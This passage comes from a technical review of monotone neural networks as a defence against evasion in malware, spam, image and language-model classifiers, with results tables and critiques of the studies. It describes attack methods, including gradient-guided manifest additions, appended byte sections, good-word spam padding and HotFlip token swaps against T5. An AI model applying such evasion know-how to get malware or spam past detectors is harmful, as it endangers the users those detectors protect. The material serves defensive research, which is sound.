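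In the example, suppose the attacker can also add calls to either function, which gives δ = (1, 0) or (0, 1). A row of L with weights a and b is then safe exactly when 0 ≤ a ≤ b. The network can use the total number of calls, or the number of CreateFileEx calls alone, but not the number of CreateFile calls alone. If the attacker can replace either call with the other, a must equal b, so the layer has to merge the two features, as Incer and colleagues did by hand.

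The proof assumes that δ has finitely many possible values and that training has covered all of them. Histograms don't fit this assumption well, because the effect of adding text depends on what the program already contains. If a character makes up 30% of a 100-character program, adding 200 other characters lowers its share to 10%, but a share of zero stays at zero. A linear layer also can't extract anything useful from the shares alone, because adding enough of the character with the lowest weight pulls the weighted sum down towards that weight. If all the weights are equal, the sum is constant. A safe combination would have to include other features, such as the length of the text.

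On EMBER, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%. Gimenez and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that uses the same 1,033 attack examples to discard every feature that any of them lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features beat ERDALT on both measures, with an AUC of 95.2% and a robustness of 100%. With monotone boosted trees, the simpler method also had 100% robustness, but its AUC was 86.7%. The attack examples and the test attacks came from the same software toolkit, so these results don't show how well either method handles unfamiliar transformations.

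Removing parts of ERDALT shows what each contributes.

| Linear layer | Monotone network | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Yes | No | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| No | Yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The linear layer improved both measures, with or without the monotonicity constraint. The constraint reduced robustness by 10.5 percentage points without the linear layer but raised it by 5 points when the layer was present. This is the pattern to expect if monotonicity helps only when the attacker can't lower the features, though the 5-point gain is only ten programs out of 200.

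## Tests on malware, spam and images

In 2018, researchers published four tests of monotone detectors. Two included attacks. The other two measured only accuracy and relied on the proof that adding features can't lower the score. Later work has shown that the loss of accuracy varies a great deal and can be much larger than the early tests suggested.

### Boosted trees on Windows programs

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014 by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. They counted a program as malicious if at least four products flagged it. Their detectors were boosted decision trees, not neural networks. The ordinary detector used all 200,000 features, and the monotone one used roughly 100,000, leaving out those an attacker could easily change in both directions.

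To imitate real use, Incer and colleagues chose five dates, trained a monotone detector and an ordinary one on 500,000 scans from before each date, and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%, while the ordinary one caught 74.6% with a rate of 0.9%. They call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The monotone detector also had half as many features, so the gap doesn't show how much the monotonicity constraint alone reduces detection.

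They then avoided most of the drop in detection by flagging a program if either detector flagged it. To keep the combined false positive rate at about 1%, they made each detector flag fewer programs. Averaged over the five dates, the pair caught 75.2% of the malware, slightly more than the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56.0% by itself, and an attacker who can only raise its features can't get any of that malware past the pair, but this guarantee doesn't cover the other 19%, which only the ordinary detector caught.

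Monotonicity did not stop the monotone detector from going out of date. After training on scans from before March 2013, it caught 44.3% of the malware from June 2014, while the ordinary detector caught 46.6%. Their false positive rates had risen to 4.6% and 3.8%, respectively.

### Hard and relaxed constraints

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tested neural networks on Drebin, a dataset of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. The dataset records 545,333 yes-or-no features, and the average app has only 48 of them.

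The network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, a design that Grosse and colleagues had earlier built and attacked. Their attack uses the network's derivatives to find the feature that most lowers the malware score, switches it on, and repeats. It only adds features to the app's manifest, which declares what the app needs, because these additions don't change what the app does.

| Network | Evaded | Malware missed | False positives |
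|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 96.7% | 6.29% | 0.21% |
| Non-negative | 0% | 6.29% | 0.75% |
| Penalty on negative weights | 18.86% | 11.15% | 1.71% |

The non-negative network missed no more malware than the unrestricted one, but it raised over three times as many false alarms. Among 10,000 apps with the same share of malware as the dataset, each network would catch about 404 malicious apps, but the unrestricted network would raise 20 false alarms and the non-negative one 72.

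Kouzemtchenko tried to recover accuracy by penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, but this did worse on every measure, possibly because later layers can magnify a small negative weight. A weight of −0.01 adds almost nothing to the penalty, but if the next weight is 100, the path lowers the score by 1. Penalising negative signals inside the network didn't help much either.

Kouzemtchenko also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first one's output probabilities. At first it seemed to work, with as few as 3.4% of attacks succeeding. But 95.3% of the attacks Kouzemtchenko designed against an unprotected network succeeded on a distilled one. Distillation had hidden the derivatives that the attack follows without removing the weakness. This can't happen with non-negative weights, because the proof doesn't depend on how the attacker searches.

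### Scores that can only rise as a program runs

*Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) studies detectors that read a log of a running program's events, such as writing to a file or starting a process. The detector can stop the program as soon as the detection score crosses a threshold. With an ordinary network, the verdict can switch back and forth between malicious and benign as the log grows.

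They therefore made every step from the log to the score monotone. The network extracts patterns that link types of event to the files and other objects involved, and new log lines can only extend these patterns or create new ones. It uses the absolute values of its weights. For each feature, it takes the largest value over all patterns instead of the average, which a new pattern could lower.

The training set had 2.9 million logs and the test set had 1.2 million. In the live test, a program's final score was the highest score it reached at any point in its log.

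| Network | AUC, complete logs | AUC, live |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9998% | 51.1% |
| Monotone, linear | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Monotone, deep | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Monotone, min-max | 99.4% | 99.4% |

A monotone score is always highest at the end of the log, so the monotone network's two results are the same. The ordinary network did hardly better than guessing in the live test because it relied heavily on evidence that a program was benign. Until that evidence appears, a harmless program can look malicious. But the test was harsh, since the network had learned from complete logs and a single early peak in its score counted against it. Its live result also comes from only 1,000 logs.

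On complete logs, out of a million pairs of one benign and one malicious program, the ordinary network ranks about 2 in the wrong order, and the best monotone network about 6,200.

In one example, a ransomware program was encrypting files, and the deep monotone network's score crossed the threshold after about 350 events, early enough to save the remaining files. However, the score can never fall, so anything suspicious a benign program does counts against it for as long as it runs, which may be weeks. The logs came from a laboratory test environment and were probably too short to show how many false alarms this would cause.

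### Malware detection from raw bytes

Fleshman and colleagues tested non-negative weights on two detectors that read the raw bytes of Windows programs, using 2 million files for training and 80,000 for testing. One, MalConv, is a neural network that turns each byte into eight learned numbers, scans the file for patterns, and keeps the strongest response to each pattern. The other is a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid. Its inputs record which of a million common six-byte sequences the file contains.

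The attacker knew each model's weights and could append an unused section of any size to a malicious file. The attack on MalConv used derivatives to choose the appended bytes, while the attack on the logistic regression added the sequences with the most negative weights.

| Detector | Accuracy | Malware caught | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
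| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Non-negative byte sequences | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

The attack on ordinary MalConv failed for 4.6% of files only because their scores had rounded to exactly 1, which gave the attack a zero gradient. Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could work around this. The ordinary byte-sequence detector missed every file once the attacker had added 41 sequences.

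0.6% of files evaded non-negative MalConv because the new section replaced padding, which the network treated as slightly suspicious. It had probably learned this because malicious files in the training data were shorter on average than benign ones and so had more padding. The files that evaded detection were all small, and the new section made up half of each modified file. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

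MalConv's design explains why padding was the only weak point in this test. Appended bytes don't change how strongly the original bytes match a pattern, so the strongest response can fall only if it came from a stretch that included padding. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the eight numbers that represent padding at zero during training, so that padding contributes no evidence.

The constraint's main drawback was that MalConv missed 11.2% of malware, up from 2.8%. Precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, hardly changed. At these rates, non-negative MalConv catches more malware overall than the unconstrained version if attackers alter more than about 9% of malicious files in this way.

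### Spam

Spammers can use the same approach by adding words common in legitimate email. Lowd and Meek called this a "good word" attack in 2005. Fleshman and colleagues trained logistic regressions on two public collections, one of 37,822 emails from 2006 and the other of 75,419 from 2007. About two-thirds of each collection was spam. The features recorded which of the 10,000 most common words an email contained.

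| Filter | Accuracy | Spam caught | Precision | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 0% |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 0% |

An attacker who knew the weights could get every spam message past the ordinary filters by adding seven words in 2006 or four in 2007. The non-negative filters give these words a weight of zero, so adding them has no effect on the result.

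The loss of accuracy is much larger than for malware, and it affects legitimate email too. If the test emails had the same mix as the full collections, these figures imply that the share of legitimate email blocked rose from about 5% to 15% in 2006 and from 0.2% to 7% in 2007. Few people would accept a filter that blocks 15% of their legitimate email. The filter still did better than an earlier defence by Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, which under attack caught 74.3% of the 2006 spam with a precision of 77.2%.

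### Images

Non-negative weights alone don't protect an image classifier that uses a softmax, because an attacker can make "cat" improbable just by raising the score for "dog".

Fleshman and colleagues therefore gave each class its own yes-or-no output between 0 and 1, and divided each output by their sum to get probabilities. If the "cat" output stays at 0.95, the probability of "dog" can't exceed 1/1.95, or about 51%. To raise it to 99%, the attacker has to push the "cat" output down to about 0.01. Fleshman and colleagues expected non-negative weights to make that harder.

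They first trained ordinary networks, then retrained them with the new outputs and non-negative weights in the final fully connected layers. This lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Non-negative final layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 72.2% | 71.7% |
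| Tiny ImageNet | 56.6% | 56.3% |

The loss is small partly because the earlier layers, which make up most of the network, can have negative weights. This also means that the network isn't monotone in the pixels and has no guarantee. By comparison, Neacșu's fully non-negative image classifiers lost between 3 and 32 points.

In the main test, the attacker tried to make the network assign a high probability to a chosen wrong class. A moderately strong attack that changes the image in many small steps never raised that probability above about 30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or about 2% on the other two datasets. For the three datasets with small images, an attack counted as a failure if it changed the image too much.

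This benefit is limited because most attackers only need the network to choose a wrong class. The constrained networks were easier to fool than ordinary ones when the attacker would accept a low probability for that class, and on CIFAR-100 such attacks succeeded 99% of the time. A system could reject low-confidence predictions. On CIFAR-10, rejecting those below 40% would lower accuracy by only 1.2 points.

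Fleshman and colleagues state that two stronger attacks, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner, defeat the defence, and they call the multi-class case "a weakness of our approach". They also found no benefit when the attacker would accept any wrong class. They compared their networks only with ordinary softmax networks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the non-negative weights and how much from the separate outputs.

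### Later work on bytes and call graphs

*Mal2GCN* reports that attacks in several later studies evaded non-negative MalConv, and that in its own tests the model caught only 0.08% of altered malware. The paper attributes the weakness to the step that turns bytes into numbers. Byte values are labels rather than amounts, so changing a byte doesn't make the input larger or smaller, and the network can't be monotone in the bytes whatever the signs of its weights.

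The detector in *Mal2GCN* instead starts from a program's call graph, which records which functions call each other. For each function, it counts how often each of 500 library calls and 500 pieces of text appears. One network combines each function's counts with those of its neighbours in the graph, and a second network classifies the result. Adding a call can't reduce any of the counts.

On a dataset of 58,157 programs, making all the weights non-negative reduced accuracy only from 97.44% to 96.41%. The attack changed a program's source code by inserting harmless-looking code that never runs.

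| Non-negative weights in | Altered malware caught |
|---|---|
| Neither network | 40.05% |
| The classifier only | 8.55% |
| The graph network only | 98.85% |
| Both | 100% |

Training an unconstrained version on 2,000 altered programs raised its detection rate to only 75.2%.

These results are less general than they look, because all 2,000 altered test programs came from the source code of a single tool for hiding malware. The guarantee also covers only code added inside existing functions, because the detector averages over all of a program's functions and adding new ones can lower the average.

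Other researchers have tried to protect raw-byte detectors with smoothing, which classifies many partial copies of a file and combines the results, so an attacker who changes a small part of the file affects only some of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) compares several versions. Before any attack, ordinary MalConv caught 94.2% of 500 malicious files, a version that deletes random bytes caught 97.4%, and versions that divide the file into chunks caught between 91.2% and 96.8%.

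In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), smoothing reduced MalConv's accuracy on unaltered files from 98.7% to 98.3%, and accuracy stayed above 94% with up to 40% of the bytes corrupted. Smoothing therefore seems to reduce accuracy less than non-negative weights do. But Gimenez and colleagues object that its guarantees cover only small changes, while malware authors can add as much as they like.

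### Microsoft's antivirus software

In 2019, Microsoft reported that its Defender antivirus service used three monotone models, each for a different kind of attack. It had deployed the first ones, which were logistic regressions, in late 2018, prompted by the work of Incer and colleagues.

The monotone models catch less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Microsoft combines their results with those of its other classifiers. Microsoft reported that one monotone model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. The models target malware such as LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a valid digital signature to look trustworthy.

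This is good evidence that a large company found monotone models useful, but it is the vendor's own account. Microsoft did not give a false positive rate or say how many devices the service protected in total. The 200,000 figure also doesn't show how often attackers tried to evade detection by adding harmless features, because ordinary classifiers miss malware for other reasons too.

Combining classifiers can also weaken the guarantee. It still holds if one alarm from a monotone model is enough to block a file, as in Incer and colleagues' pair. But if another model combines all the results, benign scores from the ordinary classifiers might outweigh the alarm. It is unclear whether Defender still uses these models, and there seems to be no outside evaluation of them.

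### A larger test in 2026

Herzog and colleagues ran the most thorough recent comparison, on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from 30 later months. Every month, they trained it further on the 400 new apps it was least certain about, using the correct labels. Unlike Incer and colleagues, they gave the ordinary and monotone versions of each detector the same features, so their comparison isolates the effect of the constraint much better.

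Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of malware caught. They attacked the detectors with five methods that inserted as many as 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious app. None of these attacks evaded any fully monotone detector. The table shows F1 with no attack and F1 when an attacker who knew the model altered all the malware.

| Detector | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Monotone, either case |
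|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues' set-based network | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

The constraint clearly helps the linear model and the boosted trees under attack, but not the neural network. The fully non-negative network had a lower F1 than the ordinary one even when every malicious app had been altered as an attack. The ordinary network could recover partly because some of the altered apps were among the 400 it learned from each month. Constraining only the last layer, which gives no protection against the strongest attack, still reduced F1 to 17.5.

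This neural network has the same basic design as Kouzemtchenko's, but the constraint lowered F1 far less in Kouzemtchenko's test. If that test data had the same share of malware as the full dataset, F1 fell only from about 94 to 89. One likely reason is that Herzog and colleagues used 10,000 features instead of 545,333, so a benign app more often has every feature of a malicious one. They also tested on apps from later years, which is harder for any detector.

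The set-based network, which uses every feature, had the highest F1 under attack, but it beat its unconstrained version by only 1.7 points. Without an attack, the constraint lowered its F1 by 9.7 points. The constraint helped more against persistent attackers, who kept altering each app until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be selected for labeling. Under this attack, the unconstrained version's F1 fell to 30.3, while the monotone version's stayed at 38.4.

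### Accuracy lost and evasion prevented

The rows below use different datasets, measures and attacks, so the useful comparison is between the ordinary and monotone detectors within each row.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary → monotone | Evaded: ordinary → monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, Windows programs | Malware caught | 74.6% → 61.9% | Not tested |
| Kouzemtchenko, Android apps | False positives | 0.21% → 0.75% | 96.7% → 0% |
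| Chistyakov and colleagues, complete logs | AUC | 99.9998% → 99.4% | Not tested |
| Fleshman and colleagues, MalConv | Accuracy | 94.1% → 89.4% | 95.4% → 0.6% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, byte sequences | Accuracy | 95.5% → 91.1% | 100% → 0% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, 2006 spam | Accuracy | 96.5% → 82.6% | 100% → 0% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, 2007 spam | Accuracy | 99.7% → 93.6% | 100% → 0% |
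| Fleshman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy | 92.3% → 91.6% | Stronger attacks defeat it |
| *Mal2GCN*, call graphs | Accuracy | 97.4% → 96.4% | 60% → 0% |
| Herzog and colleagues, boosted trees | F1 | 38.1 → 23.9 | 100% → 0% |
| Herzog and colleagues, neural network | F1 | 37.5 → 13.1 | 100% → 0% |
| Herzog and colleagues, set-based network | F1 | 48.1 → 38.4 | 96.5% → 0% |

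## Monotone layers inside larger networks

Many of the detectors in the last section lost accuracy because every path from input to output had to obey the constraint. A designer can reduce this loss by making one part of a network monotone and leaving the rest free. If a free network u turns the input into features, and a monotone network m turns the features into the output, the whole network computes

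f(x) = m(u(x)).

If a network computes f(x) = m(u(x)), where m is monotone and u is unconstrained, then u(x) ≤ u(y) implies f(x) ≤ f(y). But f need not be monotone in x, because u can map a larger input to smaller features. For example, if u(x) = −x and m(z) = z, the output falls as x rises. Any function can be written as m(u(x)) by letting u compute the function and m copy the result.

This also limits how much m can protect against attacks. An attacker changes x and may be able to lower u(x), which is why malware detectors with non-negative weights only in their last layers were still easy to evade. The corner argument gives the exact range of m over a box of features, but the box must contain every u(x) the attacker can reach. The corner argument can't provide that box, because u is an ordinary network that isn't constrained to be monotone.

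### MonoNet

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez designed MonoNet to make predictions easier to explain. Unconstrained layers feed a small "interpretable layer", and a monotone head connects that layer to the outputs. To explain a prediction, a user works out what each interpretable unit detects and then checks whether the unit raises or lowers each output. The second step is easy because each unit affects a given output in the same direction for every input.

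To let units either raise or lower outputs, MonoNet multiplies unit i by a learned number αᵢ before the head and output j by a learned number βⱼ after it. The effect of unit i on output j then has the sign of αᵢβⱼ. These signs can all be chosen independently only when there is one output, although Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez write that every unit can have any direction of effect on every output. If one unit raises the scores of classes A and B, no other unit can raise A and lower B. With 8 units and 20 classes, as in their main example, only 27 of the 160 directions can be chosen freely.

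They also measure the strength of each effect by 1/(αᵢβⱼ). The slope is αᵢβⱼ times the head's slope, so this measure gives the right direction but can rank the strengths in reverse order.

The main example sorts 81,075 immune cells into 20 types using the levels of 13 surface proteins. MonoNet's accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 88.9% for a decision tree limited to five levels and 99.6% for an unrestricted tree with 17 levels. One interpretable unit was most active in cells with high levels of the proteins CD19 and CD38, and it raised the score for immature B cells, which fits known biology. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that more activity in this unit makes the model more likely to choose that type, but as we saw earlier, monotone scores don't guarantee this.

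They also checked whether the head helps classify the cells. They grouped the cells by their activations in each layer and compared the groups with the predicted types. The match was worst at the interpretable layer and improved through the head, so the head helps separate the types in this model.

On six sets of medical images, MonoNet was between 0.2 and 14 percentage points less accurate than ResNet18, a standard image classifier. MonoNet had only one unconstrained convolutional layer, so its small size may explain much of the gap.

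Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) traced the misreading of a handwritten 5 as a 3 to one filter and the part of the image that activated it. They warned that editing that part would have "unpredictable results", because the output is not monotone in the pixels.

### Free parts that supply context

Part of a network can have unconstrained weights without breaking the monotonicity guarantee, as long as it doesn't receive the inputs in which the output must be monotone. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses a network with positive weights to model the probability that an event has happened by a given time. That probability can't fall as time passes, but it can depend on the patient's other data in any way.

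Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, applies the same idea to a borrower's history of balances or missed payments, x₁ to x_T. The model keeps two running summaries, a fading total and a record high:

e_t = αe_(t−1) + g₁(x_t) and m_t = max(m_(t−1), g₂(x_t)).

If g₁ and g₂ are monotone and α is positive, raising any x_t can't lower either summary. The score is a monotone function of the two summaries, so it can't fall either. An unrestricted network can set α from economic data, because α is then the same for both histories being compared. If α depended on x_t, the guarantee would fail. Suppose the fading total is 10 and g₁(x) = x. With x_t = 1 and α = 0.9, the new total is 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. If raising x_t to 2 also lowered α to 0.5, the new total would be only 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7.

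Tan trained models on mortgages from a boom and tested them on mortgages from a crisis. Adding two economic series as ordinary inputs to the final model made it less accurate. Using the same series to control the monotone part raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 on loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac. The gain was small but appeared in all five training runs. In a separate comparison, learned monotone features added nothing when the final model could also use a large set of unconstrained hand-made features.

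LinkedIn uses a monotone layer at the output end of the network. In *Isotonic Layer* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an unconstrained network gives each item a relevance score, and a monotone curve turns the score into a probability, for example of a click. The curve consists of about 500 short segments, whose non-negative slopes can depend on context, such as the item's position on the page. Within the same context, an item with a higher score never gets a lower probability. It can get a lower one if it appears further down the page, because people click more on items near the top. The layer doesn't guarantee anything about how the score depends on the raw data.

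### Monotone feed-forward layers in a language model

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector h, its hidden state. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token's vector separately. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) made only the feed-forward layers monotone.

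Their motivation is that adding evidence to a prompt shouldn't weaken a conclusion, and adding a safety instruction shouldn't make the response more permissive. They suspect that models break these rules partly because features can cancel one another inside the feed-forward layers. They leave attention unconstrained so that it can handle negation and exceptions, much as a monotone circuit can take negated inputs even though it has no NOT gates. Non-negative weights wouldn't make attention monotone. *Monotone and Separable Set Functions* proves that adding an item to a set can lower the output of an attention layer followed by a sum.

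Each feed-forward layer becomes

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah).

Each of the p rows of the matrix A is a direction in hidden-state space that represents some property, such as the severity of a situation. The designer fixes these directions before training, for example by fitting linear classifiers to pairs of weaker and stronger prompts. The vector s = Ah holds p scores, one for each property, and g is a non-negative network that maps p numbers to p numbers. The matrix A⁺, which satisfies AA⁺ = I, converts the output of g into a change in the hidden state.

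The proof that this preserves order has two steps:

1. Multiplying the update by A gives AF(h) = Ah + AA⁺g(Ah) = s + g(s).
2. If s ≤ s′, then g(s) ≤ g(s′), so s + g(s) ≤ s′ + g(s′).

The update preserves order in the scores but not necessarily in the entries of h. Suppose h has two entries and the only score is s = h₁ − h₂, so that A = [1, −1] and A⁺ has entries ½ and −½. With g(s) = max(0, s), the update sends (2, 1) to (2.5, 0.5) and (4, 1) to (5.5, −0.5). The score after the update rises from 2 to 6, as proved, but the second entry falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

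The guarantee covers one feed-forward layer at a time. Attention and normalisation come between these layers and can reverse the order of the scores. A stronger prompt also may not produce higher scores in the first place. Cooper and colleagues state that the whole transformer is not monotone.

### The T5 experiment

They tested the idea on T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, roughly 40% of them in its feed-forward layers. They replaced those layers with monotone ones and trained the model to summarise text, using about 150,000 dialogues, articles and abstracts. They compared it with a baseline that had ordinary feed-forward layers and the same training data, and with the original T5-small without this extra training.

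The main attack, HotFlip, uses the gradient of the loss (the model's error on the correct summary) with respect to each token's vector. It replaces the five tokens with the largest gradients, each with the token that should raise the loss most according to the gradient. Cooper and colleagues attacked 100 news articles and counted an attack as successful if the loss rose by more than 10%. They also searched for universal triggers, short strings that raise the loss when placed before any input.

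ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches a human one, based on the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order.

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned baseline | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | 26.6 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| ROUGE-L, XSum | 13.3 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| HotFlip success rate | 69% | 63% | 19% |
| Average rise in loss, HotFlip | 21.3% | 16.2% | 5.2% |
| Rise in loss, universal triggers | 0.97% | 0.89% | 0.73% |

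The difference in HotFlip success is far too large to result from the chance selection of articles. The triggers barely affected any of the models, so they provide almost no evidence either way.

The monotone model's 19% is more fairly compared with the fine-tuned baseline's 63% than with the original model's 69%, which the paper's abstract uses. The abstract's claim that summaries got only marginally worse is true relative to the baseline, but ROUGE-L fell by 2.4 points, or 9%, relative to the original model. The final loss was 2.54 for the monotone model and 2.21 for the baseline, so the monotone model typically assigned about 28% less probability to the correct next token.

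The monotone model's higher starting loss also makes a 10% rise harder to achieve. The reported increases imply that the loss before the attack was about 2.7 for the monotone model and 2.2 for the baseline, so an attack had to add about 0.27 and 0.22 respectively. This explains only a small part of the result, because attacks raised the loss by an average of 0.14 for the monotone model and 0.35 for the baseline.

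A rise in loss also doesn't show how much worse the summaries became. At one point Cooper and colleagues define success as a 10% drop in ROUGE-L, but they report no ROUGE scores under attack.

All the published figures come from one trained model of each kind. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two other random seeds and got identical results, but they attacked the same trained models, so the repeats don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

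They also write that monotone models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. They did not test any jailbreaks, and a summariser like this one has no trained refusals to overcome.

### The missing control

The new layers differ from the old ones in more than the signs of their weights. They take only the p scores in Ah as input and can change the hidden state in only p directions. They also have almost no effect at the start of training, whereas the baseline starts with T5's pretrained feed-forward layers. Either difference might make the model less sensitive to a changed word, so the experiment may not be "isolating monotonicity itself as a causal factor", as Cooper and colleagues say it is.

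Training a model with the same update and the same A, but letting the weights of g have any sign, would separate these effects. Cooper and colleagues report no such model. They also don't give p or say which A they used, so it is unclear how restrictive the update was. If A was the identity matrix, which their definition allows, the layers could read and change the whole hidden state, but the "scores" would be its individual entries, which have no obvious meaning.

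The image-feature experiments in *MonoCon* (Gokhale, 2025) show how much this control can matter. Gokhale added a small monotone head to a pretrained image network and trained the two together, then repeated this with an identical head whose weights could have any sign. Here "effective dimensions" is the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features, and the error measures how well those directions reconstruct the features of new images.

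| Model | Accuracy | Effective dimensions | Error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 77.75% | 125 | 6.40 |
| Head with free signs | 78.32% | 78 | 4.15 |
| Monotone head | 77.01% | 14 | 4.13 |

Gokhale uses "robustness" to mean low reconstruction error, not resistance to attacks. The error fell by a third with both the constrained head and the head with free signs (middle row), so the constraint did not cause the reduction. It did make the features much more compact.

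### The saturation argument

Cooper and colleagues suggest that monotone layers weaken the gradients that HotFlip uses. If the activation in g levels off for large inputs, as tanh does, a unit with a large input has a slope near zero and passes on almost no gradient. Because the first layer of g has non-negative weights, raising the scores can only push such a unit further into its flat region.

Each step is correct for an activation of this kind, but the argument doesn't apply to ReLU, which is flat only for negative inputs. As we saw earlier, with ReLUs in g the slopes can only grow as the scores rise. T5's original feed-forward layers use ReLU, and Cooper and colleagues don't say, even in the appendix, which activation they used in g.

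Even with tanh, the effect is limited. As a function of the scores s, the layer computes s + g(s), so its Jacobian is I + J_g, where J_g is the Jacobian of g. If every unit in g levels off, J_g goes to zero and the layer passes the gradient on unchanged. Replacing a word can also lower some scores, which can bring units back out of their flat regions.

Smaller gradients wouldn't necessarily stop HotFlip. The attack uses gradients only to rank tokens and their possible replacements, so dividing every gradient by 100 would not change its choices. Its success rate could fall because the loss responds less to changed words, or because the gradient predicts less accurately which changes do damage. In the second case, the model would still be vulnerable to an attacker who searched differently, as Kouzemtchenko's distilled malware detector was.

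Two simple tests could help tell these explanations apart. One gives the monotone model the altered articles that fooled the baseline. The other tries many random replacements and keeps the most damaging ones, which needs no gradients. Cooper and colleagues report neither test for word replacements. They also don't report the size of the gradients or how many units had saturated, so saturation is still only a guess at why the success rate fell.

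### Other work on transformers

Cooper and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026. As of December, nobody seems to have published a replication or tried the method on a larger model.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces the transformer's normalisation layers with a function that acts on each number separately, and finds that monotone functions give higher accuracy than hump-shaped or oscillating ones. The experiment concerns training, not attacks. But an increasing function of this kind would preserve the componentwise order, which layer normalisation does not. If the feed-forward layers were also monotone, only attention could break the order.
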